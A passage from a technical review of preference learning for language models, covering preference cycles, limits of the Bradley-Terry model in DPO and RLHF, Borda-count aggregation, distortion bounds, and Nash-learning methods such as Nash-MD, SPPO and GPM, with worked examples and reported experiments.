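P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂ n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that don't depend on n. The chance that the majorities are free of cycles therefore shrinks exponentially as responses are added.

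The simplest case, where every judge picks a ranking completely at random, shows why. With three judges and three responses, a cycle occurs only if the judges hold the three different rankings of Condorcet's example, or the same three reversed. This happens in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or 5.6%. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate triples, each with an independent 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 43%. With 300 responses it is at least 99.7%.

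Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the more general Luce model, since judges don't rank responses at random. Each response has a positive weight λ. A judge picks a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then repeats this with the remaining responses. Better responses have larger weights and tend to rank higher, but cycles still become nearly certain.

#### How realistic the assumptions are

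The Luce model is a strange place to look for failures of the Bradley-Terry model. Under it, the probability that a judge prefers response i to response j is

λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j)

which is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula with the score r = log λ. The population as a whole fits the model perfectly and contains no cycles. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a fixed number of judges and recording only what most of them said.

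Suppose judges follow the Luce model in the example where A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 84.5%. A panel of three will still produce a cycle 1.7% of the time because of which judges happen to be on it. A larger panel will do so less often, but with enough responses, a panel of any fixed size will produce a cycle among some three of them.

Small panels are realistic, since few datasets have more than five labels per pair. But a reward model fits probabilities to all the labels together rather than reproducing each panel's majority, and accidental cycles tend to average out as the data grow. For a population like this one, more labels would lead to the right scores. The theorem therefore shows that recorded majorities will contain cycles, which is much weaker than showing that human preferences contain them.

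Other assumptions also make cycles more likely than they may be in practice:

- The weights must stay within fixed limits however many responses there are. A large set then necessarily contains many responses of almost equal quality, and cycles among them do little harm.
- A judge's opinions of different responses are independent apart from the weights. Real judges apply the same tastes throughout. If an odd number of judges differed only in their ideal length for an answer, and each always preferred the response closer to that ideal, their majorities could never form a cycle.
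- One cycle anywhere is enough to count, even among poor responses. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them.

They can answer the last objection, because under the same assumptions the probability that some response beats all the others also falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√n for a panel of three. But this result again concerns the majorities of a fixed panel, whereas in the population the response with the largest weight beats every other.

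Real cycles arise only when a population's preferences are divided in particular ways, as they were in Condorcet's example. Liu and colleagues simulated every possible way of dividing people among the six rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the divisions gave a cycle. That figure would apply only if all divisions were equally likely, which they surely aren't. The usual datasets are poorly suited to measuring whether actual preferences among chatbot responses are cyclic. Detecting a cycle requires three responses that have all been compared with one another, but Sun and colleagues note that each response typically appears in only one comparison.

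### Whether a reward model needs more than the right order

Sun and colleagues also offer the main defence of using the Bradley-Terry model in practice. A reward model meant to find the better response only has to rank responses correctly, so changing the scores makes no difference as long as the order stays the same. The model can therefore be wrong about how often A beats C and still be useful, as in the example where every comparison split 70 to 30.

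"Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling" shows that the Bradley-Terry loss is only one way to achieve order consistency, meaning that the reward model ranks responses in the same order as the true reward. Another way is to train a classifier on single responses, each labelled as the winner or loser of its comparison, and use the predicted log-odds of winning as the score. In more than 12,000 runs with six base models and two datasets, this classifier was also effective. Since a method that doesn't model score differences can also work, the Bradley-Terry model's success needn't mean that it correctly describes how people choose.

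This view also helps explain why reward models work with so little data per response. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, used the Bradley-Terry model to rank 130 models from 1.7 million votes, or over 26,000 contests per model. A response in a preference dataset usually has just one contest, far too few to estimate its score separately. A reward model instead learns which features of a text tend to win. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained this way approaches the true preference probabilities as data accumulate, if a sufficiently smooth true reward exists.

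*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, similarly accepts that human preferences are often intransitive and uses the Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation. To improve the approximation, the developers direct extra labelling to pairs that are hard for the current model to rank, and correct or give less weight to labels that form cycles in conflict with a trusted reward model. Their labels reached an agreement rate of 93% on objective tasks and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for purely human labelling. This is a sensible way to remove mistakes, but it would also treat a genuine cycle as an error, because the trusted model gives every response a single score and so can't represent one.

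The defence is incomplete even when there are no cycles. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five judges rank three responses A, B, C, and the other three rank them C, A, B. C beats both of the others by three votes to two, and A beats B unanimously, so the majority order is C, A, B. But a Bradley-Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons puts A first, and predicts that 58% of judges prefer A to C when only 40% do. A's unanimous win over B raises its score by more than its narrow loss to C lowers it. The single-response classifier would make the same mistake, because A wins 70% of its comparisons and C wins 60%.

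The scores are therefore guaranteed to rank responses correctly only under assumptions that heterogeneous judges can violate. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several finished responses, but DPO and RLHF with a KL penalty also use the size of the gap between scores. In the first section's example of two equally likely responses with β = 1, the best policy wrote the better response 73% of the time when the reward gap was one point. With a gap of two points, it would do so 88% of the time, even though the ranking is the same.

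## What a wrong Bradley-Terry assumption does to the trained model

Both offline and online training can go wrong when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, because DPO's loss assumes that model and PPO usually relies on a reward model trained under the same assumption. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) observes that RLHF-style methods in general compress pairwise preferences into a single reward and then shift the reference model towards responses with higher reward. Online methods avoid the assumption only if their reward comes from another source, such as a verifier.

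Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy even when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. If the policy can represent any distribution, both methods search the same set of scores and find the same best fit, even if that fit is poor.

The proof requires that both methods use the same pairs, that the policy can express any scores, and that the loss reaches its minimum at finite scores. When one of these conditions fails, a wrong Bradley-Terry assumption can harm offline and online training differently.

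The harm may also be small, depending on how large the errors are and where they appear. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation that often works well.

### The ranking depends on which pairs were compared

In Condorcet's cycle, two thirds of judges prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Odds of two to one correspond to a score gap of log 2, or 0.69, so if the dataset almost never compares C with A, the fit puts A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. A is then 1.39 above C, and the model predicts that 80% of judges prefer A to C, when only 33% do.

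With a uniform reference model and β = 0.5, the best policy weights A, B and C 16 to 4 to 1, so it writes them 76%, 19% and 5% of the time. With the same judges' opinions, the policy would have written B 76% of the time if the missing pair had been A and B, and would have favoured C if it had been B and C. After training, judges prefer C to the policy's output about 60% of the time, up from 50% before training, even though the policy has almost stopped writing C.

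The ranking can depend on how often each pair is compared, even when the preferences contain no cycle. In the previous section's example with five judges, A came first when all pairs were equally common, although three of the five judges preferred C to A. If most of the comparisons had been between A and C, C would have come first.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting reward model depends on the distribution of the responses it was trained on, even with unlimited data.

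#### What fresh labels change

Suppose the policy above then trains online. It generates new pairs, judges label them, and the learner refits its scores to the new labels alone. About 19% of the pairs with two different responses now compare A with C, and C wins most of those. The table shows the results of repeating this process with enough labels in each round to make sampling noise negligible.

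| Round | Source of the pairs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dataset that lacks C against A | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| 2 | Policy from round 1 | 32% | 10% | 58% |
| 3 | Policy from round 2 | 16% | 43% | 41% |
| 4 | Policy from round 3 | 33% | 45% | 22% |

The swings gradually shrink, and the policy settles at a probability of one third for each response. With β = 0.1 they never shrink, and the policy puts 99.9% of its probability on A, then C, then B, then A again. Keeping the old labels would slow these swings, because each new round would make up a smaller share of the data.

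This movement does not occur with a frozen reward model. The policy may generate thousands of new pairs of A and C, but no judge labels them, so the reward model keeps scoring A 1.39 points above C. PPO therefore moves towards the same 76%, 19% and 5% split as offline DPO. An AI judge that compares the two responses directly provides new labels, so online DPO with such a judge changes the policy as the table shows.

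The evidence for this problem is a theorem and worked examples, so we can't infer from it how large the effect is in language models. One could measure the effect by pairing the same responses in different ways, having the same judges label each set of pairs, and comparing the policies trained on each set.

### When every label agrees

The Bradley-Terry assumption can also cause problems when judges always agree. Azar and colleagues consider two responses where judges always prefer the first. No finite score gap gives a probability of exactly 100%, so the fit pushes the gap towards infinity. The best policy then never produces the second response. Raising β to keep the policy near the reference model doesn't help, because any fixed penalty is negligible next to an infinite score gap.

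Judges rarely all agree on which of two responses is better, but a small sample of their labels is often unanimous. If 80% of judges prefer the first response, the correct score gap is 1.39, and with β = 1, a policy that started with equal probabilities for the two should write the first four times as often as the second. With three labels per pair, all three will favour the first response 51% of the time, and the fitted gap will then be infinite. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair in them looks unanimous.

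The sigmoid makes this worse because raising the predicted probability from 99% to 99.9% takes 2.3 points of score, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Fitting the data therefore changes the policy a lot to capture a difference that hardly matters.

#### How IPO limits the gap

IPO's reward is the probability of beating a response from the comparison policy. Because this reward lies between 0 and 1, the best policy's log-ratios for two responses can differ by at most 1/τ. In the unanimous example, with uniform reference and comparison policies, the two responses have rewards of 3/4 and 1/4, so their log-ratios differ by 0.5/τ.

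| τ (or β for DPO) | Preferred response under IPO | Preferred response under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 100% |
| 1 | 62% | 100% |
| 10 | 51% | 100% |

Azar and colleagues confirmed this in small simulations with three responses and no language model. When each pair had one label and the labels formed a consistent ranking, DPO ended up always choosing the top response at every setting they tried. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as τ increased. Under DPO, the probability of a response that had never won also fell to zero. This matters because about half the responses in a typical preference dataset have never won.

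*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang and Huang, 2023) argues that IPO doesn't apply the KL penalty properly either, because the preference data don't cover everything the reference model can generate.

#### Why reward models may suffer less

In principle, a reward model fitted to unanimous labels should also learn an infinite gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice reward models are underfitted, partly because developers regularise them, so the gap stays moderate and the KL penalty remains effective. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection. Stopping training early restores some of it, because the gap is still finite.

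The language-model experiments described earlier fit this argument but don't rule out other explanations. DPO memorised random labels more readily than a reward model did, and its win rate collapsed when β was very small, though poor coverage could also explain the collapse. Capping the score gap isn't enough to make offline training match online training. In Tang and colleagues' simulation, online training still did better when both methods used the IPO loss, which caps the score gap.

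Online DPO can bring the problem back through its labels. A reward model may estimate that one response has a 60% chance of beating another, but if it always labels the higher-scoring response as the winner, the DPO loss treats that 60% preference as certain. PPO avoids this by using the scores themselves, and DP3O's soft labels reduce it by keeping some of the reward model's uncertainty.

### Many judges, one score

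*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the judge is or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful response or the more harmless one. The reward model still has to give each response a single score, so it must combine preferences from different contexts.

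They prove that it ranks responses by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred to the other responses. The proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared. At the best fit, changing any one score slightly leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

sum over b of σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = sum over b of P(a preferred to b)

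for every response a, counting its comparison with itself as a draw. The left-hand side rises with r(a), so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. (The full proof adds a small penalty on large scores, which ensures that a finite solution exists and doesn't change the order.) This explains why A came first in the five-judge example despite losing to C.

#### A minority with more at stake

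Borda count does not reflect how much each judge cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college and learns from their feedback. Most users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For the others, information about the grant may determine whether they can afford to go.

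Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 0.5 points of utility when an answer mentions a grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.6 points. But answers that mention it lose 80% of comparisons, so their Bradley-Terry score is 1.39 points lower. With β = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the trained chatbot mentions the grant only 6% of the time.

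No method can always fix this using the verdicts alone, because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove, even unlimited comparisons don't always determine which response has the higher average utility. If low-income students gained only 1 point from the information, no verdict would change, but leaving it out would be better on average. They also point out that giving more weight to strong preferences is risky, because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

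Their results show that the reward model still ranks responses by average utility, under mild conditions, if hidden context adds random variation that is independent and has the same distribution for every response. Users' ordinary carelessness may produce roughly this kind of variation, but lasting differences in their tastes or circumstances don't, because the same users would keep favouring the same kind of answer.

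Borda count also gives judges a reason to lie. A judge who wants response A to win can vote against A's closest rival in every comparison, even when the rival is clearly better than the other response shown.

#### Measurements in reward models

Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which half the labels are for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, to test the effect of hidden context. They trained reward models on each half and on both together. They compared the models' scores for safe and unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

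| Training labels | Unsafe response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling the labels made the reward model score the unsafe response higher in a quarter of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness. However, the harmlessness-only model was useless for judging helpfulness, so some loss of safety may be unavoidable in a reward model that judges both.

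They also trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each response. For one version, judging responses by the low end of this range reduced the unsafe rate to 13.4% without changing accuracy on helpfulness. The labels therefore contained information about the conflict that was lost in a single average score.

This is the most direct evidence from language models for any of the problems in this section. But the experiment covers only reward models, and the researchers didn't train policies on them to see how often those policies would write the unsafe responses. It also doesn't test the Borda theorem exactly, because the two halves of the dataset contain different kinds of prompts, so a reward model may partly predict the kind of label from the prompt.

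#### Small changes in the pool of judges

Munos and colleagues give an example in which a tiny change in the mix of judges completely changes what the trained policy writes. There are three responses, A, B and C, and three groups of judges. Group 1 always prefers B to A, group 2 always prefers A to C, and group 3 always prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs, and groups 2 and 3 are equally large. If group 1 makes up slightly less than a third of the judges, A gets the highest Bradley-Terry reward. If it makes up slightly more than a third, B does. A policy that maximises this reward with no KL penalty will switch from always writing A to always writing B.

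A KL penalty reduces this effect considerably. If that group makes up 32.3% of the judges, the score gap between the first two responses is only about 0.02, so with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, the policy produces the first response about 22% more often than the second. This difference grows as β shrinks, and Liu and colleagues note that fully optimised RLHF tends to collapse to a single response whether or not a majority prefers that response to every other.

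### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how badly users can fare on average when a method pools their preferences. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve and the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while 3 means that users may get only a third of the average utility that was possible.

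In their model, each user gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley-Terry model:

P(user prefers x to y) = σ( k × ( u(x) − u(y) ) )

The constant k measures how reliably users choose the response they like more. (The paper calls it β, but it is not the KL coefficient.) With k = 5, a user picks a perfect response over a worthless one 99.3% of the time. Each user's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, so any failure comes from pooling different users' choices.

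Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose k is 5, and 2.5% of users give response A a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The other 97.5% give A a utility of 0 and everything else 0.01. The minority almost always chooses A, while the majority chooses against it only slightly more often than chance. These effects cancel, and every pair of responses splits 50 to 50. A's average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other response, but nothing in the pooled verdicts distinguishes it. When each user supplies only one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

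(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is about 2.5 for k = 5 and 5 for k = 10.

RLHF's distortion can exceed this minimum. Without a limit on KL divergence, it is at most the square of the expression above, or about 6.4 for k = 5, and for large k it is at least roughly k. Gölz and colleagues assume that the policy can represent any distribution. Under that assumption DPO is equivalent to RLHF, so it has the same distortion.

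#### A KL limit can make things worse

When the policy must also stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model, the worst-case distortion of RLHF and DPO grows exponentially with k. The proof uses three responses, A, B and C. For example, let k = 10, and suppose 3 users in 10,000 give B a utility of 1 and both A and C a utility of 0, while everyone else gives C a utility of 1, A 0.1 and B 0. A's average utility is then about 0.1, and B's is 0.0003.

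C beats both A and B almost every time, but B's few devoted supporters let it beat C in 0.035% of comparisons, compared with 0.027% for A. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the fit gives B a slightly higher score than A. This can harm the result only if the policy can't write C. Suppose the reference model almost never writes C and splits its probability between A and B. The KL limit then rules out C but lets the policy choose freely between A and B, so RLHF puts nearly all the probability on B, which is over 300 times worse than A.

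The example is extreme. B scores only about 0.2 higher than A, so with an ordinary KL penalty and β = 1, the policy would produce B only about a quarter more often than A. The example also requires comparisons that concentrate on a response the reference model hardly ever produces. That can happen when developers reuse pairs from other models, but not in the standard DPO recipe. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether the exponential bound holds for the standard recipe.

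Gölz and colleagues give only theoretical results and consider one prompt at a time. They point to Chatbot Arena as a possible example outside training, since it also relies on a Bradley-Terry fit and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. They prove that distortion can be unlimited for some ways of choosing pairs, so the top-ranked model isn't guaranteed to be among the most useful on average.

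### When the policy can't express the right scores

DPO can rest on a wrong preference model even if human preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly. Its scores are β times the policy's log-ratios, so they can't be right if the policy can't represent the right distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest available fit, weighting each pair's error by how often the pair appears in the data.

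The example has three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy is uniform at first and has one parameter, θ. Its probabilities are proportional to e^(−θ) for the best response, e^θ for the middle one and 1 for the worst. Raising θ makes the middle response more likely and the best one less likely, so changing θ can't make both more likely at once.

Suppose that almost all comparisons are between the middle and worst responses. The middle one wins 73% of these, and DPO raises θ to match. This makes the best response less likely, and the few pairs that include it have too little weight to prevent this. The table gives the results for β = 1 and unlimited data on every pair.

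| Training | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly middle against worst | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 48% | 20% | 31% | 1.17 |
| RLHF with an accurate reward model | 66% | 9% | 25% | 1.42 |

With the unbalanced data, DPO reverses the order of the two better responses and leaves the policy worse than it was before training. RLHF would learn an accurate reward model from the same data, because a separate model can represent all three rewards and the data contains enough pairs to learn them.

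Poor coverage does not explain this failure, because the reference model produces each of the three responses a third of the time. The failure is also worse than likelihood displacement, because the best response becomes less likely relative to both of the others.

Fresh labels would help in this example. If the badly trained policy generated new pairs and DPO were refitted to those alone, the policy would return almost to uniform after one round, and the best response would be the most likely after two. But Shi and colleagues proved that online DPO can't always repair a limited policy, and replacing the sigmoid doesn't remove the difficulty. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025), which doesn't assume a particular curve, notes that a limited policy is still chosen by how well it fits the preferences and may be far from the best one available.

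#### Indirect evidence from language models

A language model has billions of parameters, but there are vastly more possible responses, so it can't represent every distribution over them. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Gopalan and colleagues developed a correction called AuxDPO, which adds a free variable for each of the two responses in every training pair. These variables absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express, while a penalty discourages them from absorbing the part that should change the policy.

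Before training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. After training, it scored 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on part of MMLU-Pro itself raised accuracy to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. DPO training on UltraFeedback lowered accuracy in some subjects, including history, where it fell from 38.1% to 32.6%.

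These gains are large, but they don't show that DPO failed for the reason given in the theory. The extra variables could also help by absorbing noisy labels that DPO would otherwise fit. The comparison also left out RLHF, even though AuxDPO should approach RLHF's solution according to the theory. Shi and colleagues tested the limitation more directly with a partly frozen GPT-2 Large. Their experiment confirms that the problem can occur in a language model, but developers who train all of a much larger model may see far less of it.

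## Training without the Bradley-Terry assumption

A developer who doubts the Bradley-Terry model can replace the reward model, which scores each response alone, with a preference model that takes both responses as input. The developer can also train for something other than the highest score, since no response has the highest score when preferences form a cycle.

Either change can matter without the other. IPO drops the scores but still maximises the probability of beating one fixed opponent. The choice of goal can matter even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses that score 0, log 9 and log 2, and a policy that must write the first response exactly twice as often as the second. The policy gets its highest average score, 0.73, by never writing the third response. Always writing the third response scores only 0.69, but wins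 50.5% of comparisons with the policy that scores 0.73.

### A model that reads both responses

In their experiments, Munos and colleagues use a language model as the preference model. It takes a text and two summaries of it, and is prompted to output 1 or 2. They train it on human preferences with a standard classification loss. Because the model doesn't score each summary separately, its preferences across pairs don't have to be consistent, and it can represent a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

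With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a preference model's prediction for a pair of responses is the share of people who prefer the first. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this prediction doesn't depend on which other pairs were in the dataset. Munos and colleagues therefore expect that developers could keep a preference model across rounds of data collection and add to it, instead of refitting it whenever the policy's responses change.

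Preference models are more flexible than reward models, but they can take far more computation. Scoring 64 responses takes 64 runs of a reward model, while comparing every pair takes 2,016 runs of a preference model. A preference model's output can also depend on which response comes first. And it can learn cycles that come only from labelling errors, because it doesn't require preferences to be transitive.

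### The game and the Nash policy

Munos and colleagues treat training as a game. Two policies each write a response to the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that its response is preferred. The payoffs add up to one, so whatever one policy gains, the other loses. The goal is the Nash policy,

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

which does as well as possible against its worst opponent. Every policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself, so the worst case can't be better than 50%. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some policy achieves this. No other policy beats the Nash policy more than half the time.

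In Condorcet's cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. If a policy writes the three responses with probabilities a, b and c, its win rates are

- against an opponent that always writes A: 1/2 + (c − b)/6
- against one that always writes B: 1/2 + (a − c)/6
- against one that always writes C: 1/2 + (b − a)/6

For none of these to fall below one half, c must be at least b, a at least c, and b at least a. All three are therefore equal, so the Nash policy produces each response a third of the time. It wins exactly 50% of comparisons against any opponent, because every opponent is a mixture of these three responses.

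DPO and RLHF can reach the Nash policy by accident. If all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry fit gives the three responses equal scores, so training leaves the reference model unchanged. If the reference model is uniform, it is already the Nash policy. But if it produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, those probabilities will stay the same after training, and an opponent that always produces C will beat it 62% of the time.

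### Whether a policy should mix its answers

Liu and colleagues see mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, since a policy that always gives the same answer ignores everyone who prefers another. Mixing also makes the policy less sensitive to who the judges are. In an example from the previous section, a tiny change in the size of one group switched the reward-maximising policy from always writing A to always writing B. The same change hardly affects the Nash policy, which writes C with probability equal to that group's share of the judges, about a third, and splits the remaining probability equally between A and B.

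This gives minorities only limited protection. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the Nash policy mixes responses if and only if no response beats all the others by majority, and that it then uses at least three. When there are only two responses, the policy always gives the one the majority prefers, even if that majority is only 51%. In the college-advice chatbot example, where 80% of users prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, the Nash policy would never mention the grant.

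The Nash policy can also produce responses in odd proportions. In a cycle of three, it produces each response in proportion to the margin between the other two. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. A has the best average record, winning 65% of its comparisons, but the Nash policy produces A and B only a sixth of the time each and C two thirds of the time. This is the safest choice against an opponent that knows the policy, but there is no such opponent when a user asks a chatbot for advice.

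In Condorcet's example, a third of judges rank each response first, a third second and a third last, so mixing the responses shares out the good results among the judges without making the average judge happier. That seems reasonable for a poem or a question of taste, but it is much harder to defend for a medical question, or when the cycle is only noise in an AI judge's verdicts.

### Nash learning from human feedback

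To keep the policy near the reference model, Munos and colleagues subtract a KL penalty from each player's payoff and add the opponent's penalty to it:

P(π preferred to π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

They prove that this game has exactly one Nash policy. Their algorithm, Nash-MD (MD stands for mirror descent), approaches it in repeated rounds, with a step size η:

1. Build an opponent between the current policy and the reference model, by making each response's probability proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) × π_ref(y)^(ητ).
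2. Find each response's win rate w(y), the probability that it beats a response from this opponent.
3. Multiply the opponent's probability for each response by exp(η w(y)), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The result is the next policy.

The version for language models works from samples because no computer can list every possible text. The policy and the opponent each write a response, and the preference model estimates the probability p that the policy's response is better. A policy-gradient step then makes the policy's response more or less likely according to p − 1/2, minus τ times its log-ratio. The opponent mixes the two models one token at a time, because mixing them over whole responses would take far too much computation.

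The method needs samples from the current policy because a response's value depends on which responses it is compared with. A frozen reward model gives a response the same score throughout training, but in Condorcet's cycle, C has the highest win rate while the policy mostly produces A, and B has the highest once the policy mostly produces C. A fixed dataset only shows how responses compare with those from the models that generated it. The method still needs no new human labels, because the preference model can compare any pair of responses.

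Munos and colleagues trained summarisation policies against different opponents and used the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. A policy trained only against the fixed starting model won 14.8% of comparisons with an RLHF policy. Self-play, where the opponent is the current policy, reached 48.9%. The best result, 59.8%, came from an opponent that gave the starting model a weight of one eighth. The researchers warn that these results don't show that Nash learning is better than RLHF, because the learned preference and reward models may differ in quality and they did little tuning. Self-play doesn't assume Bradley-Terry and only roughly matched RLHF, so dropping the assumption brought no visible gain by itself.

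### Self-play preference optimisation

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turn self-play into a simple regression, SPPO. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes five responses to each prompt.
2. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares them with one another. A response's average result estimates its win rate w(y) against the policy.
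3. The algorithm keeps the responses with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores.
4. The policy trains on both with the loss ( ρ(y) − η( w(y) − 1/2 ) )², where ρ(y) is the log-ratio between the new policy and the one that wrote the responses.

The trained policy then generates the responses for the next round. This is semi-online training, in the terms used earlier, with one refresh per round.

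SPPO gives a response a positive target if it wins more than half the time and a negative target if it wins less. Unlike DPO, it therefore constrains each log-ratio and not just the gap between them, which should counteract likelihood displacement. This advantage does not depend on preferences being cyclic. SPPO's targets depend only on win rates, so *S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts the method to account for how similar the two responses are in meaning.

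The experiments depart considerably from the theory. The proof requires η to shrink as the number of rounds grows, but Wu and colleagues set it to 1,000 and trained for three rounds. A response with a 60% win rate then has a target log-ratio of 100 nats, and training is unlikely to get close to that in a single pass over the data. In practice, η probably acts more as a weight on each response than as a target.

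### Convergence of the last policy or the average

The guarantee for SPPO applies to the average of all the policies produced in training, not to the last one. The gap between this average and the Nash policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of training rounds. To use the average, a developer would have to save every model and pick one at random for each response, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) calls impractical for large networks. The guarantee for SPO, a similarly named method first tested on robotics and games, has the same limitation.

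Condorcet's cycle shows why the last policy can fail to approach the Nash policy. SPPO's ideal update multiplies each response's probability by exp(η w(y)) and divides by a normalising constant. The three win rates add up to 3/2, so the multiplication adds 3η/2 to the sum of the three log-probabilities. The normalising constant is at least exp(η/2), because the policy's average win rate against itself is 1/2 and the exponential function is convex. Dividing each probability by it therefore subtracts at least 3η/2 from the sum. The sum is highest at the Nash policy, where the three probabilities are equal, and from any other policy it falls in every round. The policy therefore circles the Nash policy and drifts away from it, although the average over many rounds can come close.

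Nash-MD avoids this by pulling the opponent towards the reference model. Munos and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the KL divergence between the Nash policy of the penalised game and the latest policy is at most

8 / ( τ² (T + 1) )

With τ = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.1 nats only after about 8,000 rounds, though actual convergence may be faster. Unlike the convergence speed of a related method, the bound doesn't depend on the smallest reference probability, which is extremely small for language models.

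This proof assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, which is not true of any language model. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead analyses policies with shared parameters. It starts from a simple self-play method that is equivalent to IPO with pairs from the current policy, and proves that the last policy converges with high probability. The analysis also shows that this method may be unstable, so the paper adds a stabilising step and applies the result, Nash Prox, to language models. EGPO is an extragradient method, meaning that it takes a trial step and uses the gradient there to correct the real step. In some simpler settings, such methods shrink the last policy's error by a constant factor each round.

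*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) studies games in which players see only the payoffs of their own moves. At the rate in its title, halving the error takes about 16 times as many rounds. This gives an idea of how slow guaranteed convergence can be when feedback is limited, though the paper does not cover language models or human preferences.

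### Preference embeddings that can represent cycles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, offer a cheaper preference model, the General Preference Model (GPM). It reads each response once, like a reward model, but outputs a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest version the vector has two coordinates, and the log-odds that response i beats response j are

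s(i, j) = v_i1 × v_j2 − v_i2 × v_j1

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign, so the order of presentation can't affect which one is preferred. If every response has a second coordinate of 1, the formula reduces to v_i1 − v_j1, the difference between two scores, so the Bradley-Terry model is a special case.

Cycles appear when the vectors point in different directions around a circle. For vectors of length 1, the log-odds that the first response beats the second equal the sine of the angle from the first to the second. If A is at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. Multiplying the log-odds by 0.8 gives the two-thirds majorities of Condorcet's example. The full model uses several pairs of coordinates and weights each pair according to the prompt. With enough coordinates, it can represent any set of pairwise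 preferences.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues made four small datasets of cycles, with 216 to 363 examples each. They built the cycles from UltraFeedback, which rates responses on several criteria, by changing the criterion between comparisons. For example, A might beat B on honesty while B beats C on helpfulness. GPM correctly predicted 100% of the preferences in all four datasets, while a Bradley-Terry reward model predicted 50.0% to 62.9%.

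A model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the reward model was close to its ceiling on three of the datasets. GPM trained for 50 passes and was tested on other comparisons from the data it had trained on. The experiment confirms that GPM can learn a cycle, but it isn't evidence that people's preferences contain cycles.

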